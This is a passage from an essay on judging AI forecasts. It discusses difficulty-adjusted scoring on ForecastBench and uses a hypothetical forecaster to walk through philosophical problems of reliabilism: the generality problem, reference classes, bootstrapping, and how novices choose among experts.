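On the index, perfect foresight scores 100%, and answering 50% to everything scores 50%. F would get 37% and G 51%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds warn in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is not the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51%. They first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then corrected themselves when readers objected. On a single question it is equivalent to the linear measure, which rewards exaggerated forecasts, but with ten independent questions the best strategy is already very close to reporting one's true probabilities.

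Subtracting γ in full assumes that a question that is harder for the market is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post based on the benchmark's published data, tested this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts. When the market's Brier score rose by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. A forecaster with harder questions therefore gets too much credit, by roughly a third of the extra difficulty. The effect on the superforecasters' score seems negligible, because their questions were not unusually hard or easy overall.

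The index can also change when no forecasts do. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, yet their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Dominus traces the fall to γ̄, which rose as harder questions joined the pool. This doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters on the same day, but comparing an index from April with one from August is misleading.

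Despite these faults, adjusting is much better than not adjusting. Dominus reports simulations by the institute in which the forecasters' true ranking was known. The difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The institute designed both the simulation and the winning method, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the example of F and G would also lead us to expect the plain score to do poorly.

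Every adjustment for difficulty requires some overlap in the questions forecasters answered. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that one leading model shared no questions with the superforecasters, so they compared the two only indirectly, through other models that had answered some questions in common with each. That comparison depends on the assumption that a question is equally difficult for everybody.

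### Which questions get onto a benchmark

A benchmark needs many questions that resolve soon, and data series are an easy source of them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) began with a bank of 6,435 questions, of which 4,375 came from datasets. Half of all the questions came from a single database of political violence and protest. To keep that database from dominating, the benchmark sampled equally from nine sources, five of which were datasets. A typical data question is whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over the next month than the recent average.

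Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has criticised this mix several times in 2026. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* mainly objects that most resolved questions are short-term ones about data series, where a machine has plenty of history and clear base rates to work from. Developers also know the question templates by now and can train for them. Its *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The company takes its topics from decision makers, and thinks that without them forecasting risks becoming a "parlor game".

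Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but others share part of its criticism. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by the company, quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey report, in which many forecasters noted that AI does well on data-rich questions and struggles with geopolitical judgement. Karger and colleagues themselves observe that many of the most important questions, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, have no suitable time series. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute concedes that language models may have an advantage on data questions and calls market questions a better test in some ways. It planned new data questions and a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

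The leaderboard gives market questions and data questions equal weight in the overall score, however many there are of each. By August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each data question. But market questions are not reliably hard either. Dominus found that half of them had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

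I think Good Judgment is right about importance, but the argument about difficulty is more complicated. Looking up thirty years of inflation figures is slow for a person and trivial for a machine, so how easy a question is depends on which of them is answering. No choice of γ can fix this, because the formula gives each question only one difficulty. Asking decision makers for topics would bring in questions with more at stake, but the selection would then depend on who counts as a decision maker, since a ministry, an AI company and a trade union would commission very different questions about AI.

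### Questions with no outcome

All these corrections for difficulty require knowing the outcome. Until a question resolves, the baseline, the crowd and the market have no Brier scores, and fixed effects and item response models have no scores to fit. These methods can show afterwards that a question was hard, but we can't use them today to measure how hard it is to predict when AGI will arrive, or how much credit a forecaster would deserve for getting it right.

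The nearest substitute uses the forecasts themselves. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a measure of difficulty based on the normalised entropy of the average forecast. For a yes-or-no question with an average forecast of c, this entropy is −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c). It equals 1 when c is 50%, and falls to 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A separate measure records how far the forecasters disagree, since an average of 40% can come from forecasters who all say 40% or from a group split evenly between 5% and 75%.

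Entropy measures how unsure the forecasters are, which matches difficulty only if they are right to be that sure. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to gold-level performance by AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. The entropy of that forecast is 0.16 bits, so the question would have counted as easy. If 2.3% had been the right probability, their expected Brier score would have been 0.02, but their actual score was 0.95. Entropy therefore puts some of the hardest questions, those that everybody confidently gets wrong, among the easiest.

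Someone could instead use a rating from resolved questions that look similar. For the arrival of AGI, these might be old questions about other inventions, questions about benchmark scores, or questions of any kind that were forecast decades ahead. The ratings would probably be very different, and the choice between them depends on what kind of question the arrival of AGI is.

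## The generality problem for AI forecasters

A forecast, like a question, belongs to many kinds. Suppose that in October 2026 Nora, a researcher at an AI company, gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems will do all of the company's research without human help. She reached this figure by extending the trend in METR's measurements of task length by two years and then adjusting for what she had seen at work. She also has an excellent record of forecasting elections and wars. To find out whether her forecast came from a reliable process, we first have to say what the process was. "Extending a trend", "judging from inside a company" and "forecasting by someone with a good record" are all correct descriptions of it.

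Tang admitted that he had not fully solved the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998) argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that the problem makes process reliabilism hopeless.

### Tokens, types and three requirements

In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happened only once, and philosophers call it a process token. A token produces only one belief, so it can't tend to produce true beliefs. Only a process type, which can have many instances, can have a useful truth-ratio.

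But Smith's token is an instance of "vision", "identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves" and "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction". The last type is usually hopeless, since most solid obstructions are not windows. Until someone says which type counts, reliabilism gives no verdict on her belief. Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution:

- **It must be principled.** A general rule has to choose the type. If we choose case by case, we are like someone who says that the "suitable type" of horse wins races, and decides what made a horse suitable after seeing which one won.
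- **It must give defensible results.** Beliefs from the more reliable types should be the ones that seem better justified.
- **It must stay true to reliabilism.** Someone could recognise only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". This would give sensible verdicts, but the quality of the evidence would be doing all the work.

In 1985, Feldman described two opposite mistakes in choosing a type. A type so narrow that it has only one instance has a truth-ratio of either 0 or 100%, depending on whether that one belief is true. A very broad type groups good and bad beliefs together. "Nora's forecast of automated research, made this October" is too narrow, and "forecasts about technology" is probably too broad.

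### Five descriptions of one forecast

Nora's forecast belongs to at least the five types in the table. The evidence is uneven across these types and very thin for some.

| Process type | Evidence about its reliability | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend, on any subject | On the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, neither individuals nor their median beat a rule that trends continue | Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly |
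| Extending AI benchmark results by two years | Forecasters have often expected too little progress on benchmarks, which suggests that extending the trend might have beaten them | Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the trend may reach the top of the scale first |
| Judgement by someone with a good geopolitical record | Superforecasters do very well on politics and economics up to about a year ahead, but gave an average of about 10% to four AI achievements that happened | Four outcomes, all of them positive |
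| Insider judgement at an AI company | Sarma and colleagues report that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions | Disagreement limits how many insiders can be right, but not which ones are |
| Forecasts of unprecedented technology | Fifteen dated predictions of human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's database had already failed by 2012 | Until the technology arrives, only the failures can resolve |

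The fifteen failures are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from a biased sample. A 1970 prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 has already resolved, but one that it would arrive by 2040 has not. Until human-level AI arrives, every resolved prediction of this kind will be false, even if many of the unresolved ones are correct.

The type might also have to include the question's framing. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move researchers' estimates for the same definition of advanced AI by ten to fifteen years. Nora might have given a different answer if a colleague had asked her in what year the chance would reach 40%.

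A method's measured reliability also depends on which years we count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a challenge from the philosopher Matthew Frise, based on the fact that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another. Trusting a weather forecast, for example, is a better method now than it was twenty years ago. Similarly, the predictions of human-level AI since 1950 may be weak evidence about Nora's method, because nobody in 1970 had a series of measurements like METR's to extend. But they may be strong evidence if people in every decade have found some new reason to think their own method was better.

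### How wide is the domain "AI"?

Definitions of expertise face the same problem, because an expert is an expert about a domain and any question belongs to many domains. Suppose Nora has answered 200 questions about technology that have resolved, and that an average Brier score below 0.20 is good enough. Her 40 forecasts of AI benchmarks one year ahead averaged 0.10, and her 20 benchmark forecasts further ahead averaged 0.25. Her 60 forecasts about AI's effects on work and law averaged 0.31, and her 80 about other technologies averaged 0.10.

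| Domain | Questions | Nora's average Brier score | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks one year ahead | 40 | 0.10 | Yes |
| AI benchmarks | 60 | 0.15 | Yes |
| AI | 120 | 0.23 | No |
| Technology | 200 | 0.18 | Yes |

Whether she is good enough changes twice as the domain gets wider. She has clearly proved herself at forecasting benchmarks a year ahead, but that domain doesn't include her question about automated research. The question belongs to the wider domain "AI", where she isn't good enough, and to the still wider domain "technology", where she is.

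A wide domain can also hide errors. When Prieto pooled the Metaculus forecasts, the opposite biases of two kinds of forecast cancelled out, so the pooled result alone gave no reason to correct either kind.

A layperson's question about automated research can't fix the domain in which she looks for an expert, because automated research hasn't happened yet and nobody has a track record on it. She has to move to a wider domain that includes resolved questions, and she could choose software benchmarks, the automation of skilled occupations, or companies' deadlines for their own products. Each contains something similar to her question, but a person could easily be reliable about one and hopeless about another.

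### Processes that psychology recognises

Some reliabilists hope that psychological facts will determine the relevant type. William Alston, whose theory Tang adapted, proposed that only one type is psychologically real for each belief, namely the function that actually took the person from certain features of her experience to the belief. This excludes types defined by details that play no part in the process, such as the colour of Smith's socks.

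For Nora, the proposal also excludes some of the types that people argue about most, because they aren't steps in her thinking. Whether automated research is unprecedented is a fact about history. Her good record on elections is also excluded, though the skill behind it may be a step. That leaves extending a trend and adjusting the result.

Even this can be described at several levels. Conee and Feldman compare it with boiling a pot of water at sea level. The same events can be described as boiling water at sea-level pressure, boiling water at some pressure, or boiling a liquid, and all three descriptions are physically real. Similarly, what Nora did can be described as extending METR's measurements, extending a benchmark trend, or extending a trend.

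Alston also suggested making the type as specific as possible, so that any difference in input that affects the belief makes a different type. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of Jones, who recognises an elm by numerology. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves with exactly that look, so his maximally specific type is perfectly reliable, and his belief counts as justified. The result is even odder for forecasts, because if a type can only produce the belief that AI will do all the research by 2028, then either everyone who uses it is right or everyone is wrong.

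In the philosopher Jack Lyons's more developed version, the type is the whole algorithm that produced the belief, together with the conditions that affect how it runs. For Smith, those conditions would include the lighting and how she distributed her attention. This is plausible for vision, because psychologists can measure how lighting affects accuracy. But Nora's forecast took her several days, a spreadsheet and some conversations with colleagues, and nobody has comparable laws for that kind of process.

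Much of the process also took place outside her head. Goldman originally restricted cognitive processes to events in the nervous system. Olsson (2016) notes in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* that some of Goldman's own examples break this restriction. A reliabilist could drop the restriction and assess methods instead. But *NMA Reliabilism and a Methodological Version of the Generality Problem* (2009), a paper on whether the success of science shows that its theories are true, argues that the generality problem then arises again for scientific methods.

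### Letting the context decide

The philosopher Mark Heller thinks it is unreasonable to demand one rule for every case. He argues that people use the ordinary word "reliable" without difficulty because the context shows which type of process they mean. Conee and Feldman agree that context sometimes does this. Suppose Jones says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, it is clear which type he means.

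The context of a conversation about AI forecasts often settles which type of process is meant. A journalist comparing company staff with superforecasters thinks of Nora as an insider, while an economist comparing surveys with models thinks of her as someone who extends trends. On Heller's view, one could truly call her forecast reliable and the other could truly call it unreliable.

This seems a fair account of how people talk, but it doesn't help someone who has heard both conversations and wants to know whether to believe Nora. Context can also pick out a type that the forecast doesn't belong to. In one of Conee and Feldman's cases, Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light and concludes that Smith doesn't know what it is, when in fact Smith recognised its song. A reader might similarly assume that Nora relied on secret results when she had mostly extended a public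 graph.

### Dividing by what makes a difference

The philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for choosing the relevant type in 2004. It begins with all the processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind. We divide this group by any feature that changes the truth-ratio, and continue until no further division would change it. The relevant type is the broadest resulting group that includes the process that produced the belief in question. In Smith's case, good light and a short distance would matter, but the day of the week would not.

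Defining a forecast's type by the features that affect accuracy is attractive for AI forecasts because it would make the choice of type a question of fact. The type would include the horizon if forecasts two years ahead come true less often than forecasts one year ahead, but it would not include whether the forecaster is an insider if insiders are no more accurate than outsiders.

However, Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that the rule selects either no type or a useless one. Suppose a type contains 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 40 came true. Dividing them into true and false predictions gives one group with a truth-ratio of 100% and another with a truth-ratio of 0, so the original type was not uniform. The same applies to any type with a truth-ratio between 0 and 100%. Therefore, if the rule selects a type at all, every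 true belief counts as reliably formed, including a lucky guess.

The result is just as bad for probabilities. If Nora gives a probability of 40% and we group forecasts by whether the event happened, then either all or none of the events in each group happened, so no forecast of 40% could be calibrated.

The rule still fails if we ignore small differences in truth-ratio. If a type has a truth-ratio of 80%, each true member (100%) differs from it by 20 percentage points and each false member (0%) differs by 80. Whatever the type's truth-ratio, one of the two groups differs by at least 50 points.

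A better repair comes from Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe was adapting. Salmon allowed only divisions that people can make without referring to the outcome, which rules out sorting beliefs by whether they are true. Dutant and Olsson reply with the example of someone who calls any tree with fairly large leaves a maple. He is right much more often when there are maples nearby, and "near maples" doesn't obviously refer to the truth of his belief. Under the repaired rule, his belief is reliably formed whenever he is near maples, even though his method is terrible.

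AI forecasting has its own version of this case. A commentator might extend every rising curve indefinitely, whatever it measures. If METR's trend happens to have several more years to run, the forecasts she makes now will often be right. Dividing forecasts by whether the trend still had years to run when they were made affects the truth-ratio, and the division doesn't refer to whether any particular forecast came true. She would then count as reliable about AI because of a fact she had never considered.

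### The categories people naturally use

Erik Olsson instead asks how people actually classify the ways others form beliefs. Conee and Feldman assume that nothing in ordinary conversation picks out a single type of belief-forming process. Olsson thinks this is an empirical claim and probably false.

Olsson relies on research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, who found that people prefer a middle level of classification, called the basic level. For example, they usually call a labrador a "dog", not an "animal" or a "labrador". In one of Rosch's studies, at least 530 of 540 responses used the middle-level word. Olsson thinks people prefer such words because they are broad enough to be economical but still informative. He expects that people will likewise say that Smith "saw" a tree, not that she "perceived" it or "saw it clearly through a window".

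*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) concluded that philosophical debate alone couldn't settle the matter and that experiments were needed. Olsson's colleague Martin Jönsson ran some and reported them in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). He showed participants film clips in which characters reached various conclusions, and asked how the characters had arrived at them. Without prompting, participants tended to choose the same verbs, and for some clips they all chose the same one. In a further experiment, judgements of the reliability of these processes correlated very strongly with judgements of whether the resulting beliefs were justified.

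This is good evidence that ordinary talk about justification follows ordinary beliefs about reliability, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are correct. Participants have relied on sight, hearing and memory all their lives, so their opinions of these processes are well informed. They have much less experience of multi-year technology forecasts. Even if everyone agreed that Nora had "made a prediction" or "extrapolated", we still wouldn't know how often that process succeeds.

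Olsson's rule runs into the same difficulty in its final form. Goldman objected that the verdict on reliability can flip as the description becomes more precise. Seeing someone is usually reliable, seeing someone partly hidden is not, and seeing someone partly hidden but with her face in view is reliable again. In response, Olsson proposed that we first check whether the most specific category under discussion is reliable, then choose the broadest category with the same verdict. Seeing a partly hidden person whose face is in view therefore counts simply as seeing someone.

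Suppose people consider forecasting in general unreliable and extending a trend reliable, and then someone raises the more specific category of extending a trend to an event that has never happened. The rule classifies Nora's forecast as "extending a trend" if that category is reliable and as "forecasting" if it is unreliable. The classification therefore depends entirely on the reliability of the most specific category, which is what people disagree about. Olsson admits that his account doesn't say which classification is correct when people have conflicting views.

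### Everybody's problem

Some reliabilists reply that their opponents have the same problem. Juan Comesaña argues that every theory of justified belief needs an account of what it is for a belief to be based on particular evidence, and that any such account will also solve the generality problem. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that Comesaña's solution fails and that theories that explain justification in terms of evidence face no parallel difficulty.

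Michael Bishop has a narrower argument, which fits AI forecasters unusually well. He thinks any plausible theory has to allow people to justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it by a reliable kind of reasoning. He argues that the theory then has to explain why the reliability of that kind matters, rather than the reliability of another kind that the same reasoning belongs to. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes this and describes a version of the problem specific to process reliabilism.

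Even if Conee is right about the theories, Bishop describes how people defend AI forecasts in practice. Superforecasters point to their scores in earlier tournaments, and modellers point to the regularity of past trends. Both claim that a certain kind of reasoning has worked, and a critic can always ask whether it is the relevant kind. Someone who rejects reliabilism but accepts such a defence still has to answer that question.

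Goldman has more recently replied that we don't need to specify the type at all. For example, suppose Geraldine consistently sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can't describe her grip or angle in detail, but he can reasonably conclude that she is using some fairly reliable technique. This seems right, and it would justify trusting someone with a long record of good benchmark forecasts even if we don't know how she makes them.

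Henry can do this only because he has seen many similar shots. If Geraldine tried to score from the far end of the court, he would have to decide whether she was using the same technique. Nora's forecast of automated research is closer to this long shot than to the ones Henry has seen.

### The reference-class problem

The events being forecast raise a parallel problem, known as the reference-class problem. If a probability is a frequency, the probability of a single event depends on the class in which we count it, and every event belongs to many classes. Automated AI research in 2028, for example, could be counted among the things that a benchmark trend appears to predict, the inventions that people have expected for decades, or the occasions when a company might replace a whole skilled occupation. Automated research therefore has too many reference classes, whereas some people object that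 an AI catastrophe has none.

Knowing how often predictions in each of two classes are right doesn't tell us how often predictions that belong to both are right. Suppose 100 past predictions extended a trend and 60 were right, while 50 concerned unprecedented technology and 5 were right, and that five predictions belong to both groups. All five may have been right, or none of them, and the totals would be the same. Someone who knew both records could still not know how well people do when they extend a trend to an unprecedented technology.

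The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of this problem also arise for interpretations of probability that don't equate it with frequency, unless they leave it unclear why a probability should guide anyone's decisions. He separates the question of what an event's probability is from the question of which probability to act on. He thinks the first question disappears once we accept that probability is always conditional. On this view, automated research by 2028 has no probability on its own, only a probability given that it belongs to one class or another. But he concedes that the second question remains.

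A reliabilist could similarly say that Nora's forecast is reliable as an instance of one process type and unreliable as an instance of another, and that no further fact makes one of them the correct type. This avoids choosing a type arbitrarily, but it leaves the layperson with several verdicts on the forecast's reliability and no way to combine them.

### Forecasts on which the types agree

None of these replies singles out one type for Nora's forecast. The appeal to psychology comes closest because it rules out labels that played no part in her reasoning, but "extending a trend" can still be described at several levels of generality. On Heller's view, the type varies with the conversation. Beebe's rule fails by its own standard, and Olsson's can be applied only if the type is already known.

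A reliabilist may not always need to pick a single type. Olsson notes that, strictly speaking, it would be enough to find a group of types that are either all reliable or all unreliable. Dutant and Olsson mention a proposal by Mark Wunderlich, who replaces the single reliability value with a list of values, one for each type to which a belief belongs. If every value is high, the reliabilist doesn't need to choose among the types.

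Checking several track records could help with the generality problem for some AI forecasts. When Nora predicts a benchmark score for next year, we can check her own record on such questions, the record of other people who extended the same kind of trend, and the record of forecasters on AI benchmarks generally. If all three are good, it doesn't matter which one we use to decide whether to believe her. If only her own is good, the disagreement is about whether to judge her by that record or by the broader ones, and a few more years of questions would help to settle it.

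Her forecast of automated research is different, because the types of forecast it belongs to have conflicting track records, and some have hardly any record. A sceptic can correctly describe it as one more prediction of a technology that has never existed, and an optimist can correctly describe it as the extension of a trend that has held for years. Reliabilism gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's description.

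## Being reliable and being known to be reliable

Suppose everybody agreed on how to classify Nora's forecast of automated research. They might still have no idea how often forecasts of that kind come true. At least three separate claims about her are in play:

- Nora is reliable.
- Nora is justified in believing that she is reliable.
- Other people are justified in believing that she is reliable.

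Whether someone is reliable and whether anyone has good reason to think so are separate questions, and their answers often differ. A weather forecaster who never looks at her scores may be reliable without having any reason to think so, while her employer, who does look, has excellent reasons. Someone who owes her early successes to luck may have good reason to think herself reliable and be wrong. Goldman's truth-linked definitions concern only whether a person is reliable. Arguments about AI forecasters are mostly about whether anyone has grounds for thinking them reliable, and it is easy to conclude wrongly that a forecaster is unreliable because nobody can tell whether it is reliable.

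### Facts that are hard to find out

In 2018, Goldman responded to the objection that if expertise depends on truth, people may be unable to tell whether someone was an expert until decades or centuries after her death. He accepted that this might be a common problem but denied that it counts against the definition. Something can be a fact even if it is hard to discover. For example, whether a medieval healer's herbs brought down fevers did not depend on anyone running a trial.

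The answer is slightly less secure for forecasters than for healers. Some philosophers think that a statement about an undetermined future is not yet true or false. On that view, there is not yet a fact, even an unknown one, about how many of a person's beliefs about 2045 are true. TL2 for credences mostly avoids this problem because it depends on how good a forecaster's probabilities would be across many questions. That could be a fact about her method now, just as a coin's bias is a fact before anyone tosses it.

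Goldman treated finding experts as a separate problem from defining them. Difficulty in finding them is therefore no objection to his definition, but the distinction doesn't help someone who has to choose an adviser now.

### Norman, and a forecaster like him

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, so simple process reliabilism counts it as justified. BonJour thinks it plainly is not, because from Norman's own point of view it is no different from a hunch.

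BonJour is an internalist. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes his definition, on which an internalist theory requires that everything that justifies a person's belief be cognitively accessible to that person. Reliabilism is externalist, since a process can be reliable without the person knowing it. Externalists' favourite case is the chicken-sexer, who can sort male chicks from female ones but can't say how. Many people are willing to say that she knows which chicks are male.

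The dispute is still open. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require of a believer. *Spectrum Epistemology*, a thesis on BonJour and Goldman, takes the middle position that a reliable process gives Norman's belief some standing but does not justify it.

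Imagine Ruth, an accountant who has never studied AI. When someone asks her about AI in the 2040s, a probability comes into her head. Suppose these probabilities are well calibrated and discriminate well over a wide range of important questions. Ruth has no track record and no arguments, and it has never occurred to her that she is good at this. Under TL2 for credences, she is an expert on the long-run future of AI. Goldman's definition and BonJour's verdict can both be right about her, since she may have the expertise and still be unreasonable to rely on it.

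Ruth's position is worse than Norman's in one respect, because she cannot check her reliability until the 2040s. Norman is ignorant of his power only because he has not checked. He can telephone the White House, and after twenty calls he would have good reason to trust himself.

Ruth also has evidence against herself, which BonJour stipulated that Norman lacks. People's hunches about AI often disagree by decades, so most of them must be wrong. Under Goldman's 1979 theory, a reliably formed belief was already not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give the belief up. Ruth could have considered how badly such hunches do in general. A reliabilist can therefore accept that she is reliable but deny that her forecasts are justified. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports counterexamples to Goldman's exact wording of the condition.

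Goldman later proposed other ways to handle Norman. In 1988 he called a belief strongly justified if the process that produced it is actually reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community regards the process as reliable and she has no reason to doubt it. In a village where everyone trusts astrology, a villager's horoscope beliefs are weakly but not strongly justified. Ruth's beliefs are strongly but not weakly justified. An engineer's forecast of AGI from trend extrapolation is at least weakly justified if his colleagues all trust the method and he has no reason to doubt it, but nobody yet knows whether it is strongly justified.

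### Why forecasters can't certify themselves

A forecaster might hope to improve on Ruth's position by testing her own method. Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, from 2000, shows how this can go wrong. As the philosopher Titelbaum describes the case, Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no justification for believing that it is or that it isn't. Each day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
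2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right today.

After many days she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her eyesight, the gauge, her deductions and her generalisation from many cases are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as justified, even though she has never checked the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, or the problem of easy knowledge.

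An AI forecaster could do the same. Suppose her model gives dates for a hundred future developments, and she believes each date because the model produced it. She compares the model's dates with her beliefs and finds that all hundred match. A rival whose dates are all thirty years later gets a perfect score in the same way.

One diagnosis is that Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against the gauge, so passing it is no evidence that the gauge is reliable. Another, from Jonathan Weisberg, is that she treats her own inferences about the tank as though they were observations of it. Suppose she starts with a credence of 50% that the gauge is reliable, that a reliable gauge is always right, and that an unreliable one is right half the time. Ten readings alone give her no evidence about which kind she has, so she should stay at 50%. If she had also checked the tank with a dipstick every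 day and found ten matches, she should be 99.9% sure that the gauge is reliable, but she reaches 99.9% without the dipstick.

Nobody would certify a forecasting model so crudely, but subtler versions of the same mistake are tempting. For instance, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched their estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. The match was therefore no longer evidence for the model, and they didn't treat it as such.

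In another version, from Cohen's (2002) *Basic knowledge and the problem of easy knowledge*, someone rules out an error without checking for it. She sees that a table is red and deduces that it is not a white table under red light, though she has not looked at the lamps. Similarly, a forecaster might reason that a trend will continue until 2035 and therefore will not stall in 2030. The deduction is valid, but it gives her no new evidence about whether the trend will stall. If she was worried that it might, she already had a reason to doubt that it would continue until 2035.

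According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory that allows basic knowledge, which is knowledge from a source that one does not already know to be reliable. Forbidding basic knowledge would stop the bootstrapping, but it invites scepticism, because a person would need to know that a source is reliable before using it and would have no source from which to learn this. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, instead blames too crude an understanding of "reliable". Some philosophers have tried to accept bootstrapped knowledge, but Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds their attempts unsatisfactory.

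Even if bootstrapping did give knowledge, a reliabilist could grant that knowledge only to people whose method was already reliable. The reliable forecaster and her unreliable rival would go through the same steps, and each would conclude that their own method is reliable. So the procedure can't help them, or anyone watching, find out which of them is right.

### Trusting without reasons

Perhaps the public doesn't need forecasters to certify their own reliability. If a person's way of choosing advisers reliably leads her to good ones, an externalist can say that her trust is justified even if she can't defend it.

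Suppose Helen adopts a blogger's forecasts because he reminds her of a careful teacher she once had. Suppose also that people who remind her of that teacher usually are careful, and that this blogger's forecasts are reliable. Helen is then like the chicken-sexer, and process reliabilism counts her trust as justified. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg adds that whether a belief taken from someone else is justified depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed it. On his view, Helen's justification depends on both her way of choosing whom to trust and the blogger's way of forecasting, neither of which she has looked into.

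Her neighbour Frank follows a different blogger, for equally ordinary reasons, and ends up with a date for AGI thirty years later than hers. Externalism implies that whichever of them has the reliable method is justified, but they can't learn from it which one that is. Although a theory of what justification consists in doesn't have to settle that, Helen and Frank will want a reason to prefer one blogger once they compare forecasts. BonJour thinks they are right to want something externalism can't give them. Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes his remark that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion".

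Evidence about a speaker matters even for an externalist, because it can remove a hearer's justification for believing him. In Goldman's example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You may be justified in believing him, but you lose that justification if you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that everyone has a default right to believe what others tell them. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two putative experts contradict each other, since nobody can reasonably believe both.

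Helen also can't wait to see whether the forecast is right. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski remarks that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and she suggests that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable process. That may be so once the coffee is made, but someone who has to order before tasting it has only the machine to go by.

### Four kinds of evidence without a track record

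Socrates asked in Plato's *Charmides* whether a person could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman considers a novice who must choose between two rival experts, has no usable opinions of her own, and can't become an expert in time. He lists five sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

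A novice can rarely assess the experts' arguments directly. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't check them herself. She is also badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks she can take this as an inconclusive sign of superior expertise. Quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater or well-coached witness can give them too.

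A novice can often follow more of a debate about AI than Goldman's description suggests. She can read a chart of METR's measurements and understand Naam's complaint that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. But she can't judge how much either bears on the date of AGI, and the specialists can't settle that between them. She also has to make two inferences, from a better performance in debate to greater expertise, and from greater expertise to a better chance of being right. Performance in debate is good evidence of expertise on the secondary questions, which concern the state of the arguments. Anna, who can reconstruct every argument about AI risk, would debate very well. The novice still needs to know whether such people are also right more often about the 2040s.

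Agreement seems more promising, since 1,580 researchers answered the AI Impacts survey. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when numbers add weight. Let H be the claim that AGI will arrive before 2040, and let X and Y stand for two forecasters' each believing H. The novice multiplies her odds on H by this ratio:

[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not-H)]

The second bracket is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, that bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. For example, suppose the novice starts out 50% confident in H, and X has a 60% chance of believing H if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Learning only that X believes H raises her confidence to 67%. The table shows what happens when Y agrees.

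| How Y reached her view | Chance that Y agrees with X if H is true | Chance if H is false | Novice's new credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Copies X four times out of five | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Checks X's reasoning and catches some errors | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| Uses separate evidence, and is as reliable as X | 60% | 30% | 80% |

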